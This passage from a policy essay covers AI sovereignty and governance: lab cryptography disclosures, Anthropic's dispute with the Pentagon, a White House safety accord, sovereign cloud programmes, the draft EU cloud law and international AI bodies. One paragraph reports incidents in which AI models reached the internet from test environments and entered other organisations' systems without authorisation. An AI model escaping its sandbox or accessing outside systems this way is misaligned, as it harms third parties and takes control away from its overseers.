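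Kim's argument about knowledge is easier to test. If governments can no longer see where AI is going, we would expect companies to make discoveries that matter to national security before officials know about them.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods secret.

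Finding such weaknesses has long been the work of state agencies, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The NSA keeps much of its research secret, so it may have known more than it has admitted, but the public evidence suggests that private laboratories made the discovery first.

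The companies then promptly reported the discovery to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates the private conversations to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

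According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the laboratories did so. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA was disputing reports of such a request.

The government and the companies also coordinated their public announcements. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA called on 2 December for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. When the two laboratories published their statement three days later, the White House circulated it alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The laboratories kept some independence. Their statement announced no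 pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names no sources for these claims, but if he is right, the US government has recovered much of the advance knowledge that Kim says states have lost. The government still depends on companies to report what they find, and its secrecy makes it hard for American voters to judge how officials use this power.

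Other governments had much less. The United States briefed Britain, but governments without that kind of intelligence relationship probably learned of the problem from the public warning. The bookkeeper's bank in Nairobi may use the affected encryption, yet Kenya had no say in how long the companies and Washington kept the weaknesses secret.

### Whether an AI system can hold power itself

In the cryptography case, people at the companies decided what to do with the models' results. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are more independent than this. It argues that lawmakers who classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure overlook systems that now exercise power of their own, which may be economic, epistemic (affecting what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative or physical. It proposes treating these systems as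 a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and private enterprises.

This is a claim about how institutions work, and it does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Courts treat a corporation as an actor that can own property and be sued, without supposing that it has a mind. For Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, an entity is an actor if it meets three conditions:

- Others have to arrange their behaviour around its operations.
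- They treat its outputs as decisions that require a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override it.

A market does not qualify, because it has no identifiable unit that makes decisions.

One of their examples is a bank's fraud detection system. When the system flags an account, the bank freezes it, and the customer has to respond. The bank can override the system but the customer cannot, so the same software passes the test from the customer's position and fails it from the bank's. This suggests that the bank holds the power. A traffic light also meets all three conditions for a driver, although the city controls the junction.

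Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that AI, unlike a traffic light, reaches results its designers cannot fully explain and becomes very disruptive to remove once organisations have rebuilt their procedures around it. These differences could make an owner's control weaker in practice than on paper. But showing that power had moved to the system itself would require a case in which its owner wanted to stop it and could not.

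Recent incidents partly support the view that AI models can act outside their owners' control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The models acted in ways their owners had not intended, but people's earlier decisions also mattered. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Owners can also still turn off their models, as Anthropic did in June.

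When a foreign AI model rejects a loan application from someone in Nairobi, the applicant may find the model, its owner and the owner's government equally hard to reach. The theory describes this experience well, but the applicant still needs to know which person or court can reverse the decision.

### A supplier that can refuse an army

*Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, focuses more on companies. Fried argues that as armed forces come to depend on AI, a company that can suspend its service could gain a veto over what a state does. The report's main example is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

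The Pentagon had accepted these limits in July 2025, when Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to get permission to deploy its models on classified US government networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose. Fried sees the dispute as more about authority than ethics. Terms such as "human in the loop" are open to interpretation, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to interpret them during a crisis. If every supplier set its own limits, a military operation could comply with one company's policy and violate another's.

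The outcome partly supports both sides. The government did not get Anthropic to change its terms. It gave most federal agencies six months to stop using the company's technology, which suggests they could not replace it at once. But it also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the designation in March, calling it "spectacular overreach", but an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for a stay in April. In July the company was still shut out of new Pentagon contracts.

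Anthropic challenged the government in American courts, so it was asking one branch of the state to restrain another. Private companies ordinarily have a right to decline a sale. Fried's argument would be stronger if the Pentagon had given in because no other supplier could meet its needs.

Fried also discusses *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal encyclical of May 2026, in which Leo XIV rejects "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". This distinction between power and right applies to Anthropic, which had some ability to obstruct the Pentagon but claimed only a right to set the terms of its own product.

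The report's evidence about Europe is stronger, but most of it concerns American power over Europeans. Washington issued the June order, and Anthropic opposed it. Fried overstates Washington's formal authority in one place by describing the voluntary early-access system of 2 June as a requirement.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Fried concludes that the distribution of authority inside AI companies has become a geopolitical issue. Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 shows why. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders, through a separate company, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters.

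Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no control. If investors wanted to drop the limits on military use to win contracts, they could not outvote the founders. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they would keep this vote after doing so. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

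This structure protects the founders from investors but not from export control orders, which bind the company however its shareholders vote. It matters politically where the law leaves the company a choice, such as which foreign customers get scarce capacity first. Neither Kenyans nor Americans can vote the founders out, and a Kenyan official trying to predict the company's choices would have to study its voting rules as well as American law.

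### The September accord

The US government has left many of these choices to the companies deliberately. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino explains, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

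1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people responsible for all of this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps it contains. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

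The agreement is good evidence of the companies' influence. The government responded to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet by letting the companies choose their own auditors. The agreement also makes the companies' internal politics part of national safety policy, because the fourth layer depends on independent directors, and at Anthropic the trust elects most of the board.

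The government has since become more involved. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents. The original accord contained no dates, so officials and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post)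 reports that participants at the December meeting repeated that the cryptography discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

A government that leaves a task to companies keeps its power if it can take the task back. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, and Washington showed with the June order that it can act against a company much faster than it can pass a law. It is less clear whether it wants to. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, whose investment boom has lifted growth and the stock market. If a president comes to believe that regulating AI companies would damage the economy, the companies have influence over him even if they obey every order.

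The accord gives foreigners even less. No other government signed it, and the auditors are to report to company boards. A Kenyan regulator, for example, has no right under the accord to see an audit, although Clayton later said the companies had committed to act in the interest of "the American people and the world".

### Land, electricity and permits

Territorial authorities have more leverage over buildings, since even a company that controls one of the world's best models has to persuade a county to let it build a data centre. Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition to new data centres in American communities from both Democrats and Republicans. Trump said the executives had agreed to respond with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs.

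Trump also suggested that if the opposition continued, data centres would be "forced to go overseas or other locations". This possibility limits what any one place can demand from companies. The United States as a whole can bargain hard, because it has most of the world's AI compute and few countries could quickly provide as much land and power. Kenya can refuse a data centre and keep its water and electricity for other uses, but the company could probably build elsewhere at little extra cost.

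The same problem limits Kenya's power to tax. It could tax the building or the sales a company makes to Kenyan customers, but if the tax on the building is high, the next one might be built in another country. Kenya would be in a stronger position if its neighbours set the same tax and conditions, because the company would then have fewer places to go.

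## What national and regional AI programmes gain in independence

A government can bargain over the terms of its dependence on foreign companies by taxing or refusing their data centres, and it can also try to depend on them less. Its options for reducing dependence range from buying a "sovereign" service from an American company to making everything at home. Nearly all of them leave at least one foreign supplier that could stop delivering.

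### Sovereign services from foreign companies

For a survey published in July 2026, Stanford HAI examined the main sovereignty programmes of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. It sorted the cloud products into three tiers:

- **Technical controls.** The American company owns and runs the cloud but keeps data in the customer's country or region. Microsoft also lets customers hold their own encryption keys, so that it cannot read their stored files.
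- **A local operator.** A domestic company runs the cloud using American technology. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, uses Google's cloud, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, uses Microsoft's.
- **A disconnected cloud.** Local staff with security clearance run a system that is cut off from the company's global network and sometimes from the internet. The customers are mostly armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

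Technical controls do not change which country's law applies to the company. Microsoft and AWS have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which Stanford HAI reads as an admission that they could receive one. A local operator offers more protection because a US court cannot give orders to Thales as easily as to Google, though Google could presumably still stop sending updates. A disconnected cloud should survive a remote cut-off, but there are doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

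AWS's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two tiers. AWS planned to invest €7.8 billion in it, according to a company announcement that Yew and colleagues cite. The cloud is physically separate from the rest of AWS, and only staff living in the EU operate it. But AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so the US government can still pressure the parent company. Sovereign clouds also cost more to run than ordinary ones.

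OpenAI sells countries access to its models but not ownership of them. Its OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 partnerships under way in June 2026. About half were linked to its Stargate data centre project, and six concerned only education. OpenAI adapts its models to local languages and can run them inside the partner country, but the partner cannot inspect or retrain them. Iceland traded Icelandic data for access. OpenAI shelved Britain's Stargate project without any order from Washington.

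Stanford HAI concludes that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". It relies mainly on company announcements, which are better evidence of what the companies promise than of what customers get. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all funded Stanford HAI, but that would be a reason to expect a more favourable conclusion.

### Domestic data centres with imported chips

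A country that wants to own its AI hardware can buy what Nvidia calls an AI factory, a ready-made data centre design that includes chips, networking and software. Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries by June 2026, and some designs take as little as 90 days to install. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

The buyer is often a national telecommunications company, such as Telconet in Ecuador. Local ownership is a gain because the US government has no direct authority over Telconet. Many local developers also get to use GPUs for the first time.

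The owner still needs Nvidia for new chips and usually for software. Kazakhstan had to wait for its first supercomputer because of US export controls. Nvidia's NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, according to Yew and colleagues. Licensing a cluster of 1,024 GPUs at that price would cost $4.6 million a year, on top of the chips, electricity and staff. Moving to chips from AMD or Intel would mean rewriting much of the code.

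### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with the oil industry in the twentieth-century Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and hired historians to write about its role in building a modern nation. The Saudi monarchy encouraged these accounts because they supported its claims to land. Nvidia also writes of partnership and national leadership, and a government that signs up can announce that its country is becoming an AI power.

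In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas. These allowed bargaining over the numbers while keeping British control of the reserves out of the negotiations. Yew and colleagues see a parallel in cloud companies' "sovereignty controls", many of which are renamed privacy and security tools. A ministry may negotiate at length over encryption settings without ever discussing who can suspend the service.

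Nationalising the oil did not end the dependence, because research and engineering stayed abroad and local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines. After its nationalisation, Aramco began to score suppliers on the training and salaries they gave Saudis and the research they did in the country. Yew and colleagues want governments to judge AI suppliers in a similar way, and to distinguish skills tied to one company's tools from skills that work with any company's. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, but how much independence India gains from this depends on whether those developers could also work without Nvidia's tools.

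Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies went abroad to get a resource under someone else's land, whereas AI companies arrive with something to sell, which weakens the host's position. Saudi Arabia could threaten to withhold its oil because nobody could move it, but a company that dislikes Kenya's terms can build in another country. A nationalised oil field can also produce for decades, while accelerators are out of date within a few years.

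Yew and colleagues reply that host countries do supply a resource, because people produce valuable data when they use the models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise describes data as a natural resource that countries should not export for others to refine and sell back. Huang has a commercial interest in this advice, since Nvidia sells chips to countries that follow it. Still, few datasets are as hard to replace as a large oil field. The history of oil is a better guide to how dependence can outlast foreign ownership than to how much bargaining power countries will gain by hosting data centres.

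### National models

A government that pays for its own model can decide what the model learns, when it changes and who may use it. It can also get better results in neglected languages. Singapore's SEA-LION outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages, according to Yew and colleagues. South Korea selected five teams to build national models and gave them money, compute and data. India's IT ministry chose Sarvam, a company whose voice assistants process speech on Indian servers under Indian law.

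None of the companies in Stanford HAI's survey of smaller suppliers is fully domestic, because they rely on Nvidia's chip designs, TSMC's factories, American clouds or other developers' models. The most common way to make a model local is still to adapt an American open-weight one, which is cheap but leaves the country dependent on another developer for the next version.

Making a model local also takes people to rank translations and label data. Scale AI, an American company that supplies such labour to Google, Meta and others, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. It has shut entire countries out of its platform overnight without explanation. A national programme that hired its own annotators could pay them better and would not depend on such a supplier.

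Kenya could build on N-ATLAS, an open-source model for African languages that Nigeria's government and the company Awarri developed. If Kenyan engineers improved it for Swahili and published the result, both countries would benefit without having to trust each other with their data.

### Shared compute

States can share supercomputers as well as models. European governments jointly own LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that gives researchers more computing power than most of those governments would have bought alone. Sharing has reduced the cost to each government but not the dependence on imported chips, because LUMI's accelerators are American.

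The EU's proposed EuroCloud Federation would let public bodies lend one another idle cloud and data centre capacity. The Commission would run the platform and recover its costs through fees. It estimates that administering the entire law containing the plan would cost about €35 million between 2028 and 2034, which covers officials and operations but no new data centres. Lending works when one country is busy and another is not, but it would work badly if an American provider cut off the whole continent, because every member would need the spare capacity at the same time.

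The Portulans Institute, a research organisation in Washington, treats pooled compute as a minimum fallback. By a rough calculation, an open-weight model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 H100 chips, so a shared cluster of 1,024 could hold at most 78 copies, or about 15 for each of five countries. This might keep hospitals and tax offices working, but it could not replace every service that businesses and the public use. The members would also have to agree in advance on who gets priority.

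Small countries can start pooling their demand and talent before they own any machines. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI guide for the Forum of Small States that advises its 108 member countries to do so. A joint order for chips might get better terms from Nvidia than a dozen separate ones, though the US government could still block the export.

### The whole chain

Tanner and colleagues consider full independence out of reach for almost every country. They rate China as a leader in every layer of AI, the United States in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals and energy, and the EU in every layer except compute hardware. But a country can lead in a layer and still depend on foreign suppliers. The American rating for hardware is based on chip design, not manufacturing. China has come closest to a complete supply chain, but Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia.

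Other countries are trying to fill single gaps in the chip supply chain. Japan is funding Rapidus, which aims to make advanced chips at home, and Stanford HAI cites an April 2026 Reuters report that the government had approved another $4 billion. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan, but the factory will still need lithography machines from the Netherlands. In France, SiPearl designs processors for European computers. Neither project would make its country self-sufficient, and it could take years to learn whether the chips can compete with Nvidia's on price and speed.

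### Europe's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU has the most detailed plan for using law to reduce dependence. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a draft regulation dated 3 June, nine days before Washington's order to Anthropic. It belongs to a technology sovereignty package that also includes a new Chips Act to strengthen semiconductor production, according to the European Parliament's official summary, also titled *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

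The Commission's starting point is that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent. The draft tries to increase the supply of compute and direct public money towards suppliers that foreign governments cannot easily control.

On the supply side, the goal is to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Governments would designate acceleration zones where developers get permits faster. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecommunications operators, supports faster building but warns that a few large companies could crowd smaller projects out of these zones.

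For public purchasing, the draft would create four assurance levels for cloud services:

| Level | Who checks the provider | Which public bodies would use it | Providers under foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider assesses itself | Those whose work does not affect public order | Allowed |
| 2 | Independent auditor | Those whose work affects public order, if the risk assessment selects this level | Possible, for example through a "sovereign cloud" |
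| 3 | Independent auditor | The same, for greater risks | Excluded, unless the Commission approves their home country |
| 4 | Independent auditor | The most critical work, such as defence | Excluded |

Within a year of the law taking effect, each member state would have to assess which of its public services matter for public order and which level each one needs. Any service on an unsuitable cloud would have to move within 12 months. A public body could buy from an unrecognised provider if no adequate alternative existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable offers, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. With so few large European providers, officials might use these exceptions often.

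Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI products would also have to give bidders credit for helping to build a European industry, for instance by using European hardware, but this credit could not be the deciding factor in awarding a contract.

The draft has two large gaps. Its definition of a cloud service covers remote access to an AI system but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. If a European company hosted Claude under licence, its cloud might qualify for a high level even though Anthropic, or the US government, could still withdraw the model. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) points out that the assessment also leaves out hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia's chips.

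Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam who examined the draft with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, expects it to preserve the status quo and wants stricter rules. About 70 per cent of public-sector activity would fall under level 1, which both European and American companies could meet. She would extend the assessment to critical hardware, make using several suppliers the default, and let public bodies demand a higher level for ordinary work too.

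Irion also worries about the exception at level 3. To approve a foreign country, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the country cannot force a provider to interrupt service or to enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise. The United States would seem to fail this test, given the June order and the sanctions that cut a French judge off from American services. But the Commission would decide, and it could come under diplomatic pressure. Irion therefore wants a public consultation and a published assessment for each country.

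The main objections come from outside the EU. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calls the draft discriminatory. The draft's upper levels do discriminate by who controls a company, because they address the risk of a foreign government's power over the provider. The warning about severe fragmentation is harder to accept because most public-sector work would stay open to American firms.

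Under the Commission's draft, private companies in critical sectors could choose whether to assess their risks, although the Commission could later require some to do so. That could change in the European Parliament, whose members want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that telecom operators welcomed the general direction of the Parliament's draft report but opposed extending mandatory rules to private companies that provide critical services. The operators could benefit from selling European cloud services, but they would also have to replace their own suppliers.

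In its *Cloud AI Development Act*, the German industry association Bitkom supports the four levels but asks that they stay open to trusted foreign partners.

The law is still a proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the text, so the ownership rules could become stricter or looser.

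### Managed interdependence and its rivals

Tanner and colleagues advise most countries to practise what they call managed interdependence instead of pursuing full independence. A government would map what it depends on at each layer, start with the weaknesses it can realistically fix, spread its purchases among several suppliers and partners, and insist on technical standards that let it switch between them.

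Within a year, a Kenyan ministry that uses Claude could write its software so that another model can replace Claude, keep an open-weight model ready on Kenyan machines, and sign a contract with a second cloud company. It could do little about its dependence on chip suppliers. The second contract and the backup machines would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

Spreading purchases protects against a government cutting off supply only if the suppliers answer to different governments. A ministry that adds Google to Microsoft is safer from a bankruptcy or a technical failure, but one order from Washington could still cut off both. Stanford HAI makes a similar point about American suppliers in general, whose strongest competitors are mostly American. A Chinese supplier would protect the ministry from Washington but expose it to Beijing. Managed interdependence is cheap and sensible,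 but it only reduces the damage an interruption would do, and foreign governments can still cause one.

Washington's power over access is also a problem for the coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie propose. If the United States joined, it would still control most of the compute, and its partners would need a promise of access that a later president could not easily break. Without the United States, the members would have plenty of money and engineers but would still need American chip designs. The coalition could build data centres faster than its members could alone, but whether it made them more independent would depend on the terms.

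Some middle powers have leverage. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for EuroStack, objects to relying on such leverage. The supply chain partly supports her objection, because withholding either product would take effect slowly and would hurt the country's own most important company. This leverage might discourage the United States from a long embargo, but it offers little protection against a sudden cut-off like the June order.

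The strategies can be combined because they protect against different things. A shared reserve keeps essential services running in the first weeks of a cut-off, portable software makes it easier to find a new supplier, and a coalition or a domestic chip industry could matter years later. If Kenya could afford only one, portable software with an open-weight backup would probably give the most protection for the money.

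### A larger state or something new

Sovereign clouds and AI factories move some control from American companies to national governments or firms. States also cooperate through shared supercomputers such as LUMI, but they could withdraw when an agreement ends. None of these programmes gives authority to a planetary body.

The proposed European law goes further, because parts of it are supranational. If a member state chose too low an assurance level for a public service, the European Commission could set a different one. The Commission could also settle disputes between national authorities over whether a provider qualifies. France and Germany would give up some of their own decision-making power to reduce Washington's power over them.

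However, under the law, the EU would use this authority to check where a company is based and which government controls it, as a nation-state would, but across 27 countries. Hui's criticism of Schmitt's large spaces applies to this part of the plan, since Europe would defend a larger border with a nation-state's tools. The comparison is limited, because the EU's members joined voluntarily and can leave. For them, the EU may also be the smallest unit able to do the job, which is what Blake and Gilman's rule requires.

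The draft's provisions on open source are less territorial. Public bodies would have to encourage its use and share software they develop or commission. If they published it under open licences, programmers in Nairobi could use it on the same terms as those in Paris, and sharing software costs less than sharing any other part of AI infrastructure.

Before a Kenyan cloud company could serve European governments at level 3, the Commission would have to approve Kenya, which requires an EU finding that Kenyan data protection is adequate. Kenya would also have to keep its market open to European cloud companies and give them equivalent access to its public contracts. It could then no longer reserve its ministries' most sensitive work for Kenyan companies as freely as Europe plans to reserve such work for European ones.

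## What existing international bodies for AI can do

If the proposed European cloud law passes, the Commission will be able to overrule a member state that puts a public service on a cloud with safeguards that are too weak. Very few international bodies have such power over AI. Since 2024, governments have set up a United Nations panel, a UN forum and a Chinese-led organisation, and have agreed on a human rights convention and several voluntary declarations. Their powers differ more than their names suggest, so this section uses five questions to compare them.

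| Body | Who belongs | What it may decide | Does it bind? | What it can inspect | What happens to a member that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | What its own reports conclude | No | Nothing | There is nothing to refuse |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | Nothing; the chairs write a summary | No | Nothing | Nothing |
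| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere, and the EU if it does | Recommendations and proposed amendments | Yes, for those that ratify, once enough have done so | Reports that states write about themselves | Negotiation, no fines |
| EU AI Act | The 27 EU countries | Rules for AI sold or used in the EU | Yes, including for outvoted governments and foreign companies | Companies' documents and general-purpose models | Court action and fines |
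| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Joint work on standards, safety and training | The founding agreement binds states that approve it | No known power | No known penalty |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing; it is a list of promises | No | Nothing of its own | Bad publicity |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | No fixed membership | Nothing; it is an appeal for investment | No | Nothing | Nothing |
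| Pax Silica | About two dozen countries, led by the US | Cooperation on supply chains | No | No known power | Perhaps exclusion |

### A panel for evidence and a forum for debate

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. In February 2026, it voted overwhelmingly to approve the panel's 40 members over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel assesses existing research and publishes an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

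António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This helps a country like Kenya, which could not easily pay for such a review itself. But the panel has no right to see what companies keep secret. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption, they told the US government, which briefed Britain, but the panel's mandate did not entitle it to be told.

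The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting where every UN member can speak. In July 2026 the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes these as rival approaches. The meeting had no power to choose between them, which probably makes it easier for both governments to attend, since neither risks losing a vote.

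The Security Council is much more powerful. All UN members have to carry out its binding decisions, and it can impose sanctions on those that refuse. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle require similar laws for AI models that help people make such weapons. However, the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI compute, can each veto any such decision, so the Council could not bind either of them without their consent.

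Guterres asked the Council for a less forceful approach, in which countries would agree on minimum standards for the most advanced AI systems, common methods for testing them, and a framework with independent oversight. He also repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. All of this would need the consent of the states concerned.

### The Council of Europe's convention

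The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention is a legally binding treaty, which the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and others signed when it opened in September 2024, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported. The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect once five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal for the EU to ratify the convention.

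The treaty, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), requires states that join to make sure that the AI systems it covers respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also make sure that people whose rights a system seriously affects can challenge the result. Someone in Nairobi whose loan application was rejected by a foreign model might not know where to complain. States outside Europe can join by invitation, and if Kenya did, its government would have to provide a remedy when such a rejection violated the applicant's rights.

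The treaty is weaker on private companies and national security. It applies directly to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other private firms, each state can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. National security was the US government's reason for its June order to Anthropic, so ratification would not have stopped the government from cutting off foreign users.

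States report on their own compliance to a conference of all the parties, and no international inspector checks it. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each state must also have a domestic oversight body, so the applicant in Nairobi would depend on how independent Kenya's body is.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to supranational AI law, since it binds even a government that votes against it. If a government fails to apply the Act, the European Commission can bring a case against it in the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

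The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use the output. If the company behind the Nairobi bookkeeper's accounting program began selling it in France, the company would have to follow the Act's rules for that kind of product, although Kenya has no vote on those rules.

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models such as Claude. It can demand documents from the developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to restrict it or take it off the European market. No other arrangement in the table includes such powers over an AI company.

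The law imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 accelerator can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would take about 280 days to reach the threshold. A modest national programme could therefore stay below it, while the largest American and Chinese developers would exceed it.

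Supranational law can also be delayed. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

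The Act lets the Commission keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but gives it no way to make an American company serve Europeans when the US government forbids it. During the June dispute, European officials could only protest.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to The Next Web, the founders include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia. Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, 38 countries had signed.

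Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents the new organisation as the first of its kind. The organisation is indeed intergovernmental. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent, Shanghai-based body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way.

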